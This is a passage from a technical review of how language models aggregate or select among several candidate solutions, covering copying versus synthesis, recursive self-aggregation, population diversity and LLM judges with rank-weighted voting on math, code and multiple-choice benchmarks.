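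At first, seeing the full solutions also seemed to help in this group, since aggregation beat the answers-only condition by 17.7 points. In the rerun, the advantage was 16.1 points under the original scoring rule but only 0.8 when the last answer in each response was scored. In 24 of the answers-only responses, the original rule had scored an intermediate value instead of the correct final answer. So when several candidates were correct, the model did about as well without seeing their reasoning, as it would if it were following the most frequent answer. The 13.3-point advantage from reading the reasoning when exactly one candidate was correct may be just as sensitive to the scoring rule.

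### Solutions to the wrong problem

Wrong candidates could lower accuracy because their errors are persuasive or because they give the model so much to read. To test this, Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong candidates with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 12.7% with this placebo, 17.3% with the real candidates, and 29.1% when the model solved the problem afresh in the same rerun. The placebo lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving afresh (95% interval 9.1 to 24.1). Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with the real candidates than with the placebo (interval −1.8 to 11.8), so it is unclear whether having relevant solutions made any difference.

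Part of the reason is probably that the model usually didn't solve the problem again, even though it would have done better that way. Aggregation prompts with four wrong candidates averaged 18,722 tokens, and the model wrote only 1,737 in reply. Given the problem alone, it wrote 8,310. If it had ignored the candidates and started again, it would presumably have written about that much.

The model often repeated an answer from the prompt. When it wrote a wrong answer after seeing the candidates, that answer matched one of the wrong candidates 84.5% of the time on AIME and 89.2% on HMMT. Some of these matches are coincidence, because the model tends to make the same mistakes. When it solved the problems without seeing the candidates, its wrong answers still matched them 37.1% of the time on AIME and 50.6% on HMMT. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the placebo result, in which 104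 of 192 wrong outputs gave an answer that belonged to a different problem.

A further experiment moved each wrong candidate's final answer into a separate field and replaced it with a different wrong value, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The model became 6.8 points more likely to return the new value (interval 2.3 to 11.8). Hiding the answers in that field did not measurably improve accuracy (−0.5 points, interval −5.0 to 3.6), but nearly all the solutions also mentioned their answers earlier. Displayed answers do influence what the model returns, at least in this format, but the effect looks too small to account for the whole loss.

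These results don't rule out recombination. In an artificial test, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and two different wrong candidates each supplied one of them. Aggregation got 76.7% of these problems right, while the fresh solve and the answers-only condition both scored zero. Adding two numbers from the page is much easier than finding the one sound step in a flawed solution, so this only shows that the experiment could detect recombination in a simple case. The model could also recombine successfully on some problems and still show a net loss if wrong candidates do more damage on others.

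The results come from one small model, 60 competition problems and a single round of aggregation. Each candidate also stopped at its first answer. Nearly all of this model's solutions continue past that point, and using the last answer would have changed whether about a fifth of them were marked correct, so the candidates left out some self-corrections that the aggregator might have used. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained for longer reasoning, was right so often on AIME that only three problems could supply four wrong candidates, too few to test whether wrong candidates harm it too. With eight wrong candidates on the same competition, Farmanfarmaian's model scored 3.7%, while the related Qwen3-4B scored 32.9% in Wu and colleagues' test. The gap suggests that the rates vary a good deal with the setup.

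### How much copying is there?

In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) checked whether the Sample Set Aggregator, a small model they had trained to produce one answer from several candidates, copied those candidates. The version they examined has 3 billion parameters and reads five candidates from a larger model. They sorted its outputs by whether the final answer matched a candidate and whether the correct answer was among the five.

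On five sets of mathematics problems, between 88% and 100% of the model's correct answers matched a candidate's. The share was lowest on a set of olympiad problems, where 34.9% of all outputs repeated a candidate's correct answer and 4.9% gave a correct answer that no candidate appeared to contain. When the researchers read the outputs in that 4.9%, they found that in most cases a candidate had given the correct answer in a format that their software failed to extract.

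A model whose answer matches a candidate may have copied it or solved the problem again and reached the same number. This aggregator seems unlikely to have solved the problems again, because its responses became very short during training and often just repeated the placeholder text where its reasoning should have gone. It also did more than follow the majority, since it scored 76.8% on MATH against 68.2% for voting. The best explanation for much of that gain is that it recognized correct answers, although some of it may come from tidying up badly formatted ones.

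Qi and colleagues also cut off the last tenth of each candidate, which removed the final answers. The aggregator still produced answers, though somewhat less accurately, and Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that it can synthesise. But completing the last tenth of a solution is much easier than repairing a wrong one.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, cite the copying result as one reason to train small models only to select. If synthesised answers are usually copies, a model can just select a candidate instead of writing a new answer. Training a model to select also takes less compute, because every candidate can be checked in advance, whereas each newly written solution needs its own check.

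Qi and colleagues instructed their aggregator to "identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates" and rewarded it for being right, which is reasonable for their purpose. A model with those instructions should copy, so the copying result is only weak evidence about synthesis in general. It shows that a small model can do well by copying, but we still don't know what a larger one would do if asked to build a better solution.

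### The divisors of 9!

Venkatraman and colleagues prompt a model to take the useful ideas from several candidates and write one high-quality solution. In one example, they give Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model as in Farmanfarmaian's study, four candidate solutions to a math problem. The problem is to add up every divisor of 9! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 9, or 362,880) that ends in 1.

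The new solution begins by factoring 9! as 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7. A divisor that ends in 1 can't be even or a multiple of 5, so it must be a product of 3s and 7s only. Ten such products divide 9!, and the three that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81. Their sum, 103, is the correct answer.

Venkatraman and colleagues trace parts of this answer to particular candidates. The opening is worded most like the first candidate. The factorisation uses Legendre's formula, which counts how many times a prime divides a factorial. Only the second candidate names the formula. The point about even numbers comes from the fourth. The table listing the ten products appears in none of them.

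The fourth candidate is the most interesting because it made a mistake along the way. After ruling out multiples of 5, it wrote that the remaining divisors were products of 2s and 3s, omitting the 7. It then noticed that even numbers couldn't end in 1 either, which left only powers of 3 and would have given 1 + 81 = 82. The new solution keeps the observation about even numbers and includes the 7 from the start, as recombination should. However, the fourth candidate had already spotted the missing 7 and called it "a major mistake", so the aggregator did not have to find the error itself.

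The example is good evidence that the model read the candidates and reused parts of them, but it doesn't show that the model needed them. The paper prints extracts from three of the four candidates, and each extract stops before the final answer, so one or more of the four may already have reached 103. The first candidate, for instance, had gone through all the combinations in six groups. The facts that the new solution borrows are also standard, and the same model might well have solved the problem alone. The prompt also includes a suggestion to try a different strategy if all the candidates are wrong, so when the model succeeds on an all-wrong set, it may have followed that suggestion and solved the problem afresh.

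*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) also gives an example of a correct solution drawn from attempts that were all incorrect. Such examples show that a model can answer correctly when every candidate is wrong, but to conclude that it did so by combining parts of the candidates, we would need to know how often the same model succeeds without them.

### Correcting a unanimous answer

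Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) make the strongest claims for synthesis in *Beyond Consensus*. They use a version of mixture of agents, in which several models, or several runs of one model, answer a question and an aggregator writes the final response. Their version uses a single model and rewords the question for each run, without changing its meaning, to get more varied reasoning. The aggregator then reads the complete traces, even when all the runs agree.

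They report that it sometimes corrects an answer that every run agreed on, and that its helpful corrections consistently outnumber its harmful ones. They attribute the gains to correct intermediate steps in minority traces. A single model given reworded questions also did better than a mixed group of models on science questions, competition mathematics and programming.

If every run gives the same wrong answer, there is no correct candidate to recognise, and following the most frequent answer reproduces the mistake. Any correction must therefore come from recombining steps in the traces, solving the problem afresh, or some of both. The traces may still contain useful steps, since two solutions can reach the same wrong answer by different routes. Counting corrections does not separate the two explanations, but Farmanfarmaian's control would if someone applied it to the problems with unanimous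 wrong answers.

The two papers also use different baselines. In *Beyond Consensus*, Fadnavis and colleagues count improvements on the consensus answer, while Farmanfarmaian mainly compares aggregation with a fresh solve. The 15.5% that aggregation got right when every candidate was wrong would therefore count as helpful corrections by the first measure, even though a fresh solve got more right.

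How often each kind of candidate set comes up also matters, even if the accuracies that Farmanfarmaian measured stay the same.

| Share of sets with none, one, and two or more correct | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 28.0% | 32.4% | 11.2% |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 71.9% | 51.6% | 68.8% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 84.0% | 57.3% | 87.2% |

Each method wins once. These figures show how careful experiments on different problems could reach opposite conclusions about the same aggregator, though they are not predictions, because in practice the accuracies would change with the mixture. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy (2026) proposes a similar explanation for conflicting results about whether teams of different models beat copies of one model. In that analysis, diversity helps only if the quality of the aggregation step is above a certain threshold, and hurts below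 it.

The findings are compatible. A small model can lose accuracy by reading wrong candidates and still beat the vote, and a stronger aggregator may beat both the vote and its own accuracy without candidates. The disagreement is over what causes the gains. There is reasonable evidence that models recognize a correct candidate when one is present, and following the most frequent answer could explain much of what happens when several candidates are correct. Models clearly combine parts of different candidates in artificial cases and probably do in some real ones, but in both the divisor example and the corrections of unanimous answers, the model may instead have solved the problem afresh.

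## What happens when a model aggregates its own answers again and again?

A single aggregation can use only as many candidates as fit in one prompt. Recursive self-aggregation (RSA), which Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets around this limit by repeating the step. Each call still reads only a few solutions, but over several rounds an idea from any one of them can spread to all the others. The procedure is:

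1. The model writes N separate solutions to the problem, which form the first population.
2. A program draws N random subsets from the population, each with K solutions. A solution can't appear twice in one subset, but it can appear in several subsets or in none.
3. For each subset, the model reads the problem and the K solutions and writes one new solution. The N new solutions replace the old population.
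4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been T populations, counting the first.
5. The program picks one solution at random from the last population.

The usual settings are N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, so the model writes 160 solutions, the last 144 of them by aggregation. (The paper sometimes counts only the aggregations, so that one round of aggregation is T = 1.) The final solution could be chosen by vote, but Venkatraman and colleagues always pick it at random, so their scores are the average accuracy of the last population. If N and K are both 1, the model keeps revising a single solution, which is an older method called self-refinement.

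### One round with four candidates

Suppose N = 4 and K = 2, and solutions A, B, C and D give the answers 12, 15, 12 and 20. The correct answer is 15, so only B is right, but a vote would return 12. One possible draw of four subsets looks like this.

| Subset | Answers the model reads | New answer, if the model recognises correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 and 15 | 15 |
| B and D | 15 and 20 | 15 |
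| A and C | 12 and 12 | probably 12 |
| C and D | 12 and 20 | probably 12 or 20 |

The new population has two correct solutions instead of one. In the next round, five of the six possible pairs contain at least one correct solution, so correct solutions will probably spread further. If the model had copied a random solution from each pair, the population would on average have stayed at one correct solution in four.

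This gives a rough rule for when a correct answer spreads. A lone correct solution appears in K subsets on average, however large the population is. Correct solutions therefore tend to multiply if the model answers correctly more than one time in K when it reads one correct solution and K − 1 wrong ones. With K = 4, the threshold is 25%. In the single-round experiments described earlier, Farmanfarmaian measured 67.2% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model used in most of the RSA experiments. But that figure is an average over problems, including some that the model could have solved from scratch. On a problem where one mistake is especially convincing, the rate could be below 25%, and correct solutions would tend to disappear.

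With N = 16 and K = 4, the random draw has only about a 1% chance of leaving a lone correct solution out of every subset. Nearly all losses must therefore come from calls in which the model reads a correct solution and writes a wrong one.

### Scores against voting and self-refinement

Venkatraman and colleagues compared RSA with other methods that need no training or outside checker, all using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and the puzzle games come from the Reasoning Gym collection.

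| Method | Solutions written | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Puzzle games | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| Accept or reject each solution | 160 | 48.2% | 32.8% | 50.9% | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Self-refinement | 10 | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| One aggregation of four | 5 | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 65.2% | 45.9% |
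| Majority voting | 160 | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 47.4% |

The second row shows explicit self-verification. The model judged each of its 160 solutions separately, and the score is the average accuracy of those it accepted. On AIME, self-verification raised accuracy by 4.3 points, while RSA raised it by 29.3 points with the same model and number of solutions.

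The comparison with voting is closer. RSA leads by 4.9 points on AIME, or about one and a half problems out of 30, averaged over four runs. On HMMT it leads by 12.6 points, or nearly four problems out of 30. Voting can't be used on code, because two programs rarely match exactly. On SuperGPQA, voting came out ahead by 0.8 points, which Venkatraman and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format. But that is only eight questions out of 1,000 in a single run, so the two methods are about equal there.

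RSA used more computation than voting, however, even though both generated the same number of solutions. Each of RSA's 144 aggregation calls also read four earlier solutions, for a total of 576 solutions of input. Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues note in *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) that RSA can take 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single attempt. With that many tokens, voting could have used several times as many solutions, but the gap on HMMT would probably have remained because voting accuracy levels off as samples are added.

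RSA also worked with a stronger model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model from late 2025, scored 37.8% on the public puzzles by itself and 59.3% with RSA. At the time, the score with RSA was higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think's, at about a tenth of the cost. Google's interface hides the model's full reasoning, so the team asked the model to write a summary with each answer and had it aggregate the summaries.

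Later systems have scored much higher. In April 2026, Maheswaran and colleagues reported 93.3% on the same public puzzles for RSA with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also listed a score of 97.9% for a system by Confluence Lab that writes and runs code. The Gemini 3 Flash result still shows how much RSA added to a model that failed most of the puzzles.

### What N, K and T do

The population size, N, determines how many different attempts the process starts with. A larger first population is more likely to include a correct solution, and this matters because later rounds mostly spread solutions that are already in the population.

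The subset size, K, determines how fast good reasoning spreads. Venkatraman and colleagues found the largest improvement between K = 1, where the model revises one solution without seeing any others, and K = 2. Raising K beyond 3 brought little further gain on most tasks, possibly because the model can't attend properly to the longer prompts. At the usual setting of K = 4, the prompt can contain more than 30,000 tokens of earlier solutions.

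The number of populations, T, determines how long the spreading goes on. Accuracy rose with almost every round on nearly all tasks, though on one set of pattern-recognition puzzles it fell after the fifth round. The rounds have to run one after another, so a larger T makes the user wait longer, even with enough hardware to run all the calls within a round at once.

The three settings depend on each other. With K = 4 and T = 10, raising N improved accuracy at first, but very large populations did slightly worse on AIME and the puzzle games. The researchers attribute this to good reasoning needing more rounds to spread through a larger population. They recommend a large N only with many rounds or a larger K, because a small population that mixes fully does better than a large one that mixes only partly.

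Slow mixing does not seem to explain every decline. Buvanesh and colleagues ran RSA until its accuracy stopped improving and still found that larger populations did worse on code. When they added their own method, which scores candidates jointly in random groups, larger populations helped again, and accuracy on code improved by 11 points. This suggests that a larger population can also bring in more bad candidates that aggregation fails to remove.

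### Why average accuracy approaches pass@N

Venkatraman and colleagues found that the gap between pass@1 and pass@N, where N is the population size, shrinks over the rounds and shrinks faster in small populations.

Pass@1 and pass@N converge partly because repeated aggregation makes the solutions agree. Once all N solutions to a problem give the same answer, they are either all right or all wrong, so the two scores are equal. The scores would also eventually converge if the model copied solutions at random, but pass@N would fall to meet pass@1. On AIME and HMMT, pass@N stayed roughly level while pass@1 rose towards it, which is much better evidence than convergence alone that the model favours correct reasoning.

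The paper calls pass@N an upper bound. Within any one population this is true by definition, because average accuracy can't be higher than the share of problems with at least one correct solution. But RSA could still beat the pass@N of its first population, because synthesis can produce a correct solution from wrong ones, which would raise the bound for the next round. The paper treats pass@N as a bound across rounds because it hardly rose in practice. Such rescues may have been rare, or they may have been about as common as cases where a problem lost all its correct solutions.

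The experiments of Maheswaran and colleagues suggest that models rarely recovered the correct answer from candidates that were all wrong. When none of the four candidates was correct, Qwen3 models recovered the correct answer 0% of the time on AIME 2025, and GPT-OSS models did so 3% to 9% of the time on HMMT 2025. When all four were correct, the models answered correctly 100% and 99% of the time, respectively. Farmanfarmaian found a higher recovery rate, 15.5%, but used deliberately built sets. In an ordinary run, sets of four wrong candidates probably come mostly from problems that the model can hardly solve.

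The quality of the first solutions also mattered more than the skill of the aggregator. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the first solutions and the weaker Qwen3-4B-Instruct aggregated them, they reached 88% on AIME 2025. With the roles reversed, they reached only 65%. That is lower than the 73.2% that Venkatraman and colleagues report for the weaker model in both roles, so either the two setups differ in some important way or the stronger model was poor at aggregating the weaker one's solutions.

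In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether RSA reaches correct answers that plain sampling would miss. They ran RSA with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, using N = 12, K = 3 and T = 5. They counted a problem as solved if any of the 60 solutions from any stage was correct, and compared this with 60 independent attempts.

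| Problems solved at least once | RSA | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 olympiad problems) | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| AMO-Bench-P (39 harder problems) | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| Puzzle games (100) | 79.0% | 79.0% |

Both methods start with 12 independent attempts, so the 48 solutions that RSA produced by aggregation added about as many newly solved problems as 48 more independent attempts would have. RSA can therefore exceed the pass@N of its first population, but apparently by no more than extra independent attempts would. Its advantage is that it makes correct answers more common, so a random pick is more likely to be correct.

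### Does repetition throw away correct answers?

Repeated aggregation reduces the diversity of solutions, which is partly the purpose of the method, since wrong solutions are supposed to disappear. Venkatraman and colleagues expected this loss and measured diversity on AIME by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between these lists. Diversity rose sharply after the first aggregation, then fell steadily. It fell further with a larger K and less with a larger N. The researchers admit that the measure is imperfect, and it can't distinguish losing a mistake from losing a correct answer.

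Pass@N stayed stable on mathematics but was 6% to 8% lower on LiveCodeBench by the end of aggregation. Singh and colleagues saw pass@N on LiveCodeBench fall with every round for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They conclude that RSA often discards or damages correct solutions that differ from the rest.

The two teams therefore agree that correct programs disappear, but differ mainly on how much this matters. Venkatraman and colleagues see a falling pass@N on code as compatible with average accuracy that keeps rising. Singh and colleagues point out that RSA's final accuracy rarely exceeds the pass@N of its first population, so a good enough selector could do as well by choosing directly from that population.

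The pairwise tournament V1-Infer reached 76% on LiveCodeBench with 16 original programs and 48 comparisons, which is higher than RSA scored at any point in its run. V1-Infer used 64 calls, including those that generated the programs, while RSA used 160. The case for selecting instead of aggregating therefore looks strong on code. It is weaker on mathematics, where Venkatraman and colleagues saw no comparable fall in pass@N.

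Code may suffer more because a wrong program can differ from a correct one by a single missed edge case, which is easy to overlook when reading four programs and writing a fifth. But Maheswaran and colleagues also found losses outside code. In two setups, both diversity and pass@N fell after the early rounds on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This isn't fully independent confirmation, since Singh and Maheswaran co-wrote both papers.

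Rance and colleagues measured how soon a run stops exploring. They grouped solutions with similar content and looked for "attractors", groups that a run rarely leaves once it has entered. For RSA, they counted a population as in an attractor when at least half of its 12 solutions belonged to one. Across three models and three benchmarks, between 61% and 89% of RSA runs had entered an attractor by the fourth population. In most cases the rate was higher than for self-refinement, presumably because a population of 12 has more chances to reach an attractor.

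Getting stuck is desirable if the attractor contains the correct answer. To estimate how often it doesn't, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same question where both runs ended in attractors. In 5% to 13% of pairs, depending on the model and benchmark, one run had settled on only wrong answers and the other had not. At least half that percentage of attractors, about 3% to 6%, must therefore contain only wrong answers even though the same model could have avoided them. The true figure could be higher, because both runs in a pair can miss a correct answer that the model could have found. On ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, only 22% to 26% of runs entered an attractor so early, so how often runs get stuck early depends a good deal on the task.

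### Filtering the population between rounds

Aggregation and selection can also be combined. Singh and colleagues ran RSA with N = 16 and K = 4, but after every two rounds they ranked the 16 solutions with pairwise comparisons and kept the best eight. They then drew 16 new subsets of four from those eight to generate the next 16 solutions. On AIME 2025, this hybrid reached 90% early in the run and levelled off at 93.3%, or 28 of 30 problems. The filter mostly saved time, since plain RSA reached a similar accuracy later.

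Accuracy improved more slowly with filtering by pointwise scores than with the pairwise filter or plain RSA, probably because pointwise scores bunch together, as described earlier. When 12 of 16 candidates get 10 out of 10, a filter that keeps eight has to drop four of those 12 arbitrarily, so a correct solution among them has a one in three chance of being dropped. In an unfiltered round, it has about a 1% chance of going unread. A filter that doesn't separate good solutions from bad ones therefore reduces diversity without improving quality, and its extra calls take time.

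*OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a related method that also ranks its population by pairwise comparison. It discards the bottom quarter and has the model rewrite the rest, using the criticisms each solution received during the comparisons. The best solutions also survive unchanged, which protects them from a bad rewrite. RSA lacks this protection because it replaces the whole population every round. The rewriting prompt allows the model to abandon a solution and try something else. The researchers noticed that without this permission the model tended to patch a broken approach, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment.

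A simpler precaution is to skip aggregation when the candidates already agree. Maheswaran and colleagues did this on ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using N = 4 and K = 2. They sent the model only the subsets with conflicting answers and kept the common answer for the rest. The score rose from 93.3% to 97.5%, while the cost fell from $28.85 to $7.74 per task. In another version, Gemini 3 Flash handled the subsets with less disagreement, and the score reached 97.5%, the population's pass@N, after a single round.

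### Mixing models and shortening traces

Using more than one model can also keep a population varied. Rance and colleagues sent each call at random to GPT-OSS-120B or to one of two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The share of RSA runs that entered an attractor by the fourth population was 21 to 31 percentage points lower than with GPT-OSS-120B alone. On IMO-AnswerBench, the mixture solved 87% of the problems at some stage, compared with 80% for RSA with GPT-OSS-120B alone and 83% for independent attempts by that model.

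In one example, chosen by hand, GPT-OSS-120B kept answering 17424 and Gemma often answered 132, both wrong. When GPT-OSS-120B aggregated the two solutions, it found a flaw in its own argument and changed its answer to 263, which was also wrong. In the next round it reached the correct answer, 69169. No single model had solved this problem by repeated sampling or revising its own answers. So aggregation can sometimes produce a correct answer that none of the candidate solutions had, at least when they are wrong in different ways.

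More exploration did not always improve the final answer, because the weaker models also led runs away from correct solutions. Over ten populations, GPT-OSS-120B alone had higher final accuracy than any fixed mixture of models. The researchers got a better result by gradually phasing out the weaker models until GPT-OSS-120B wrote all the final solutions. This raised RSA's accuracy by 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 on the puzzle games, at a lower cost than using GPT-OSS-120B throughout.

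*Squeeze Evolve* also uses two models, but assigns them by difficulty. The stronger model writes the first population, and a cheaper one handles later subsets that look easy, based on a model's confidence in the text of the solutions. On HMMT 2025, this scored 92.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, against 89.7% for RSA with the larger model alone, and cost 40% less. With GPT-5 mini as the stronger model, it gained 1.2 points on AIME but lost 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond, so the savings are more consistent than the accuracy gains.

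Long reasoning traces are a further obstacle because several may not fit in one prompt. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, solve this by passing on only the last 4,000 or so tokens of each trace, which can be up to 40,000 tokens long. The next prompt therefore includes how each attempt ended but not all the exploration that led there. With this version of RSA, their small model reached 91.9% on AIME 2025 and 89.6% on HMMT 2025. They had also trained it on this kind of aggregation, so a model without that training might gain less from it.

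## When can a model rescue a correct answer that is outnumbered?

When a wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one, majority voting fails every time. So does a model that simply picks the most common answer, although it may do well on an ordinary benchmark. These cases are therefore the clearest test of whether a model can judge reasoning. The model must also beat random choice, which is right 12.5% of the time when one of eight candidates is correct.

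A model can rescue an outnumbered correct answer only if the pool contains a correct candidate and the model can distinguish it from the wrong ones. The rule that turns the model's judgements into a final answer must also give them enough weight to override the larger number of wrong candidates.

### How often is there anything to rescue?

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) on 150 recent competition problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the attempts in 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), so no selection method could have corrected most of the wrong votes.

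### When the judge prefers the wrong answer

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest study of the remaining cases. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) as both solver and judge on questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedXpertQA (medicine) and MuSR (long stories that require deduction). The model wrote 16 candidates per question, and up to 128 if these included too few correct or too few wrong ones. The share of a question's candidates that were correct shows how often the model gets that question right.

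In a separate call, the judge ranked eight candidates from best to worst. It saw their reasoning in shuffled order, but not the options they chose. These rankings gave 823,988 pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate across 15,336 questions.

The judge's rank AUC (0.5 is chance) rose steeply with the model's success rate when that rate was low, and the fitted curve was halfway from chance to its maximum at a success rate of 14.7%. On the questions with the rarest correct answers, rank AUC fell below 0.5, so the judge tended to rank wrong candidates above correct ones. The fitted curve does not show this drop because the researchers fixed its lowest value at 0.5.

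To test whether the pattern arises because judging is easier when the pool contains more correct candidates, Ji and colleagues showed the judge exactly two correct and six wrong candidates for each of 12,184 questions. The pattern held, with the halfway point at 12.2%. They conclude that a model's right and wrong solutions tend to be harder to tell apart on questions it rarely solves.

Some of the correct candidates may have deserved their low rank, because a candidate counted as correct if it ended with the right option, however poor its reasoning. The model was also prompted to consider a different option each time, to make the candidates more varied, so on a hard question it may sometimes have reached the right option for a bad reason.

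The success rate at which judging becomes reliable varies by benchmark. The halfway point was 13.8% on MMLU-Pro and 29.8% on GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that the researchers analysed separately, it was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones. On MuSR, with two correct and six wrong candidates, the overall rank AUC was 0.557, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

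The pattern was similar when a different model, Mimo v2.5, judged DeepSeek's candidates. Changing the solver made more difference. When Mimo solved the questions with its optional reasoning turned off, DeepSeek ranked the candidates about equally well however rare the correct ones were. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek's ranking again improved steeply as the share of correct candidates grew, although the average rank AUC was the same in both settings (0.849). This is probably because a model answering without reasoning makes many careless mistakes, which a reasoning judge can spot even when they are in the majority, while more of the mistakes that remain once the solver reasons are hard for the judge to spot too.

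### What the judge relies on

Ji and colleagues then changed what the judge could see in 713 pools where fewer than half of the candidates were correct.

| What the judge saw | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers | 0.684 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Reasoning only | 0.655 |
| Answers swapped between candidates | 0.568 |
| Reasoning swapped between candidates | 0.482 |

The judge did almost as well with the answers alone as it did when it also saw their reasoning, which added only 0.03. It must therefore have been able to judge which option was right without that reasoning, perhaps by working on the question itself.

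Swapping the reasoning between candidates had the largest effect, lowering rank AUC by 0.173 compared with reasoning alone (95% interval 0.139 to 0.208). The researchers take this as evidence that the judge relies on the link between an argument and its conclusion, but a judge that ranked only the arguments would have scored about the same. After the swap, each argument is attached to a different candidate, so a high rank for a good argument goes to a candidate that didn't produce it. With eight candidates, a judge that scored 0.655 before the swap would be expected to score about 0.48 after it. The result shows that the reasoning strongly influenced the ranking, but not that the judge checked whether the reasoning supported the answer.

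### From a ranking to a final answer

A judge can be good at comparing pairs and still usually fail to rank a lone correct candidate first. Suppose it picks the correct candidate over any wrong one with probability 0.8, independently each time. The correct candidate then has a 0.8^7, or about 21%, chance of beating all seven wrong ones, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. To succeed half the time, the judge would need to pick correctly in each comparison with probability of about 0.91.

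Real comparisons are not independent. If the correct solution is especially clear, it will probably beat all seven wrong ones. If the seven wrong candidates all make the same mistake, the judge is making almost a single comparison, and its chance of success could be close to 0.8. So 0.21 is too low for many pools, but it shows why a respectable rank AUC doesn't guarantee good selection.

The final answer need not come from the top-ranked candidate alone. Ji and colleagues also used rank-weighted voting, in which every candidate votes for its own answer but higher-ranked candidates count for more:

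w = (k − i)^t

Here k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's rank (starting from 0 for the best), and t sets how much the ranking matters. When t = 0, every vote counts equally, as in ordinary majority voting. With eight candidates and t = 5, the top-ranked candidate decides the answer alone because its weight (32,768) exceeds that of the other seven combined (29,008).

In the earlier example of eight candidates, the correct answer is 15. The judge might rank them 15, 15, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 20.

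| Rule | Total for 15 | Total for 12 | Total for 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting (t = 0) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Linear weights (t = 1) | 8 + 7 = 15 | 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Squared weights (t = 2) | 64 + 49 = 113 | 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 90 | 1 | 15 |

Even though the judge ranked the candidates perfectly, linear weights still select the wrong answer. Squared weights select the correct one, but only by a small margin. If the judge had ranked one of the 12s second and the other 15 third, the totals would be 100 for 15 and 103 for 12, and squared weights would also select the wrong answer.

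A lone correct candidate is harder to save. If it ranks first but the other seven agree on a wrong answer, it loses at every setting up to t = 4. But the weighted vote can correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge ranks a candidate with the wrong answer 20 first, followed by five candidates with the correct answer, squared weights give the correct answer 135 points and 20 only 64. Taking the top-ranked candidate would return 20.

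Ji and colleagues tested these rules on 81,390 stored pools of eight candidates, drawn from 16,278 questions in the four benchmarks and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They applied every rule to the same candidates and rankings.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 42.5% |
| Top-ranked after shuffling the ranking | 42.5% |
| Majority voting | 63.8% |
| Top-ranked candidate | 69.0% |
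| Rank-weighted voting, t = 2 to 4 | 70.8% to 71.0% |

Taking the top-ranked candidate beat voting on every benchmark, by 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, 5.9 on GPQA, 7.9 on MedXpertQA and 10.6 on MuSR. Combining the ranking with the vote count gained almost two more points overall. Results hardly changed between t = 2 and t = 4, although the best value of t varied with the benchmark and the models.

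These pools differ somewhat from what ordinary sampling would produce. Asking the model to consider each option in turn probably spread its wrong answers over more options, and the extra attempts on difficult questions changed the mix further. This could make minority answers more common and the wrong majority weaker than usual, so the gains may differ in size in other pools.

### Small pools, rare answers and the price of judging

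The advantage of taking the top-ranked candidate depended on how common correct candidates were in the full collection for a question.

| Correct candidates in the collection | Top-ranked candidate compared with voting |
|---|---|
| Some, but under 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Over 62.5%, but not all | −3.2 points |

The gain in the first row is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Voting rarely succeeds on these questions, while a random pick would be right up to 12.5% of the time, so a judge with no skill could beat voting by several points.

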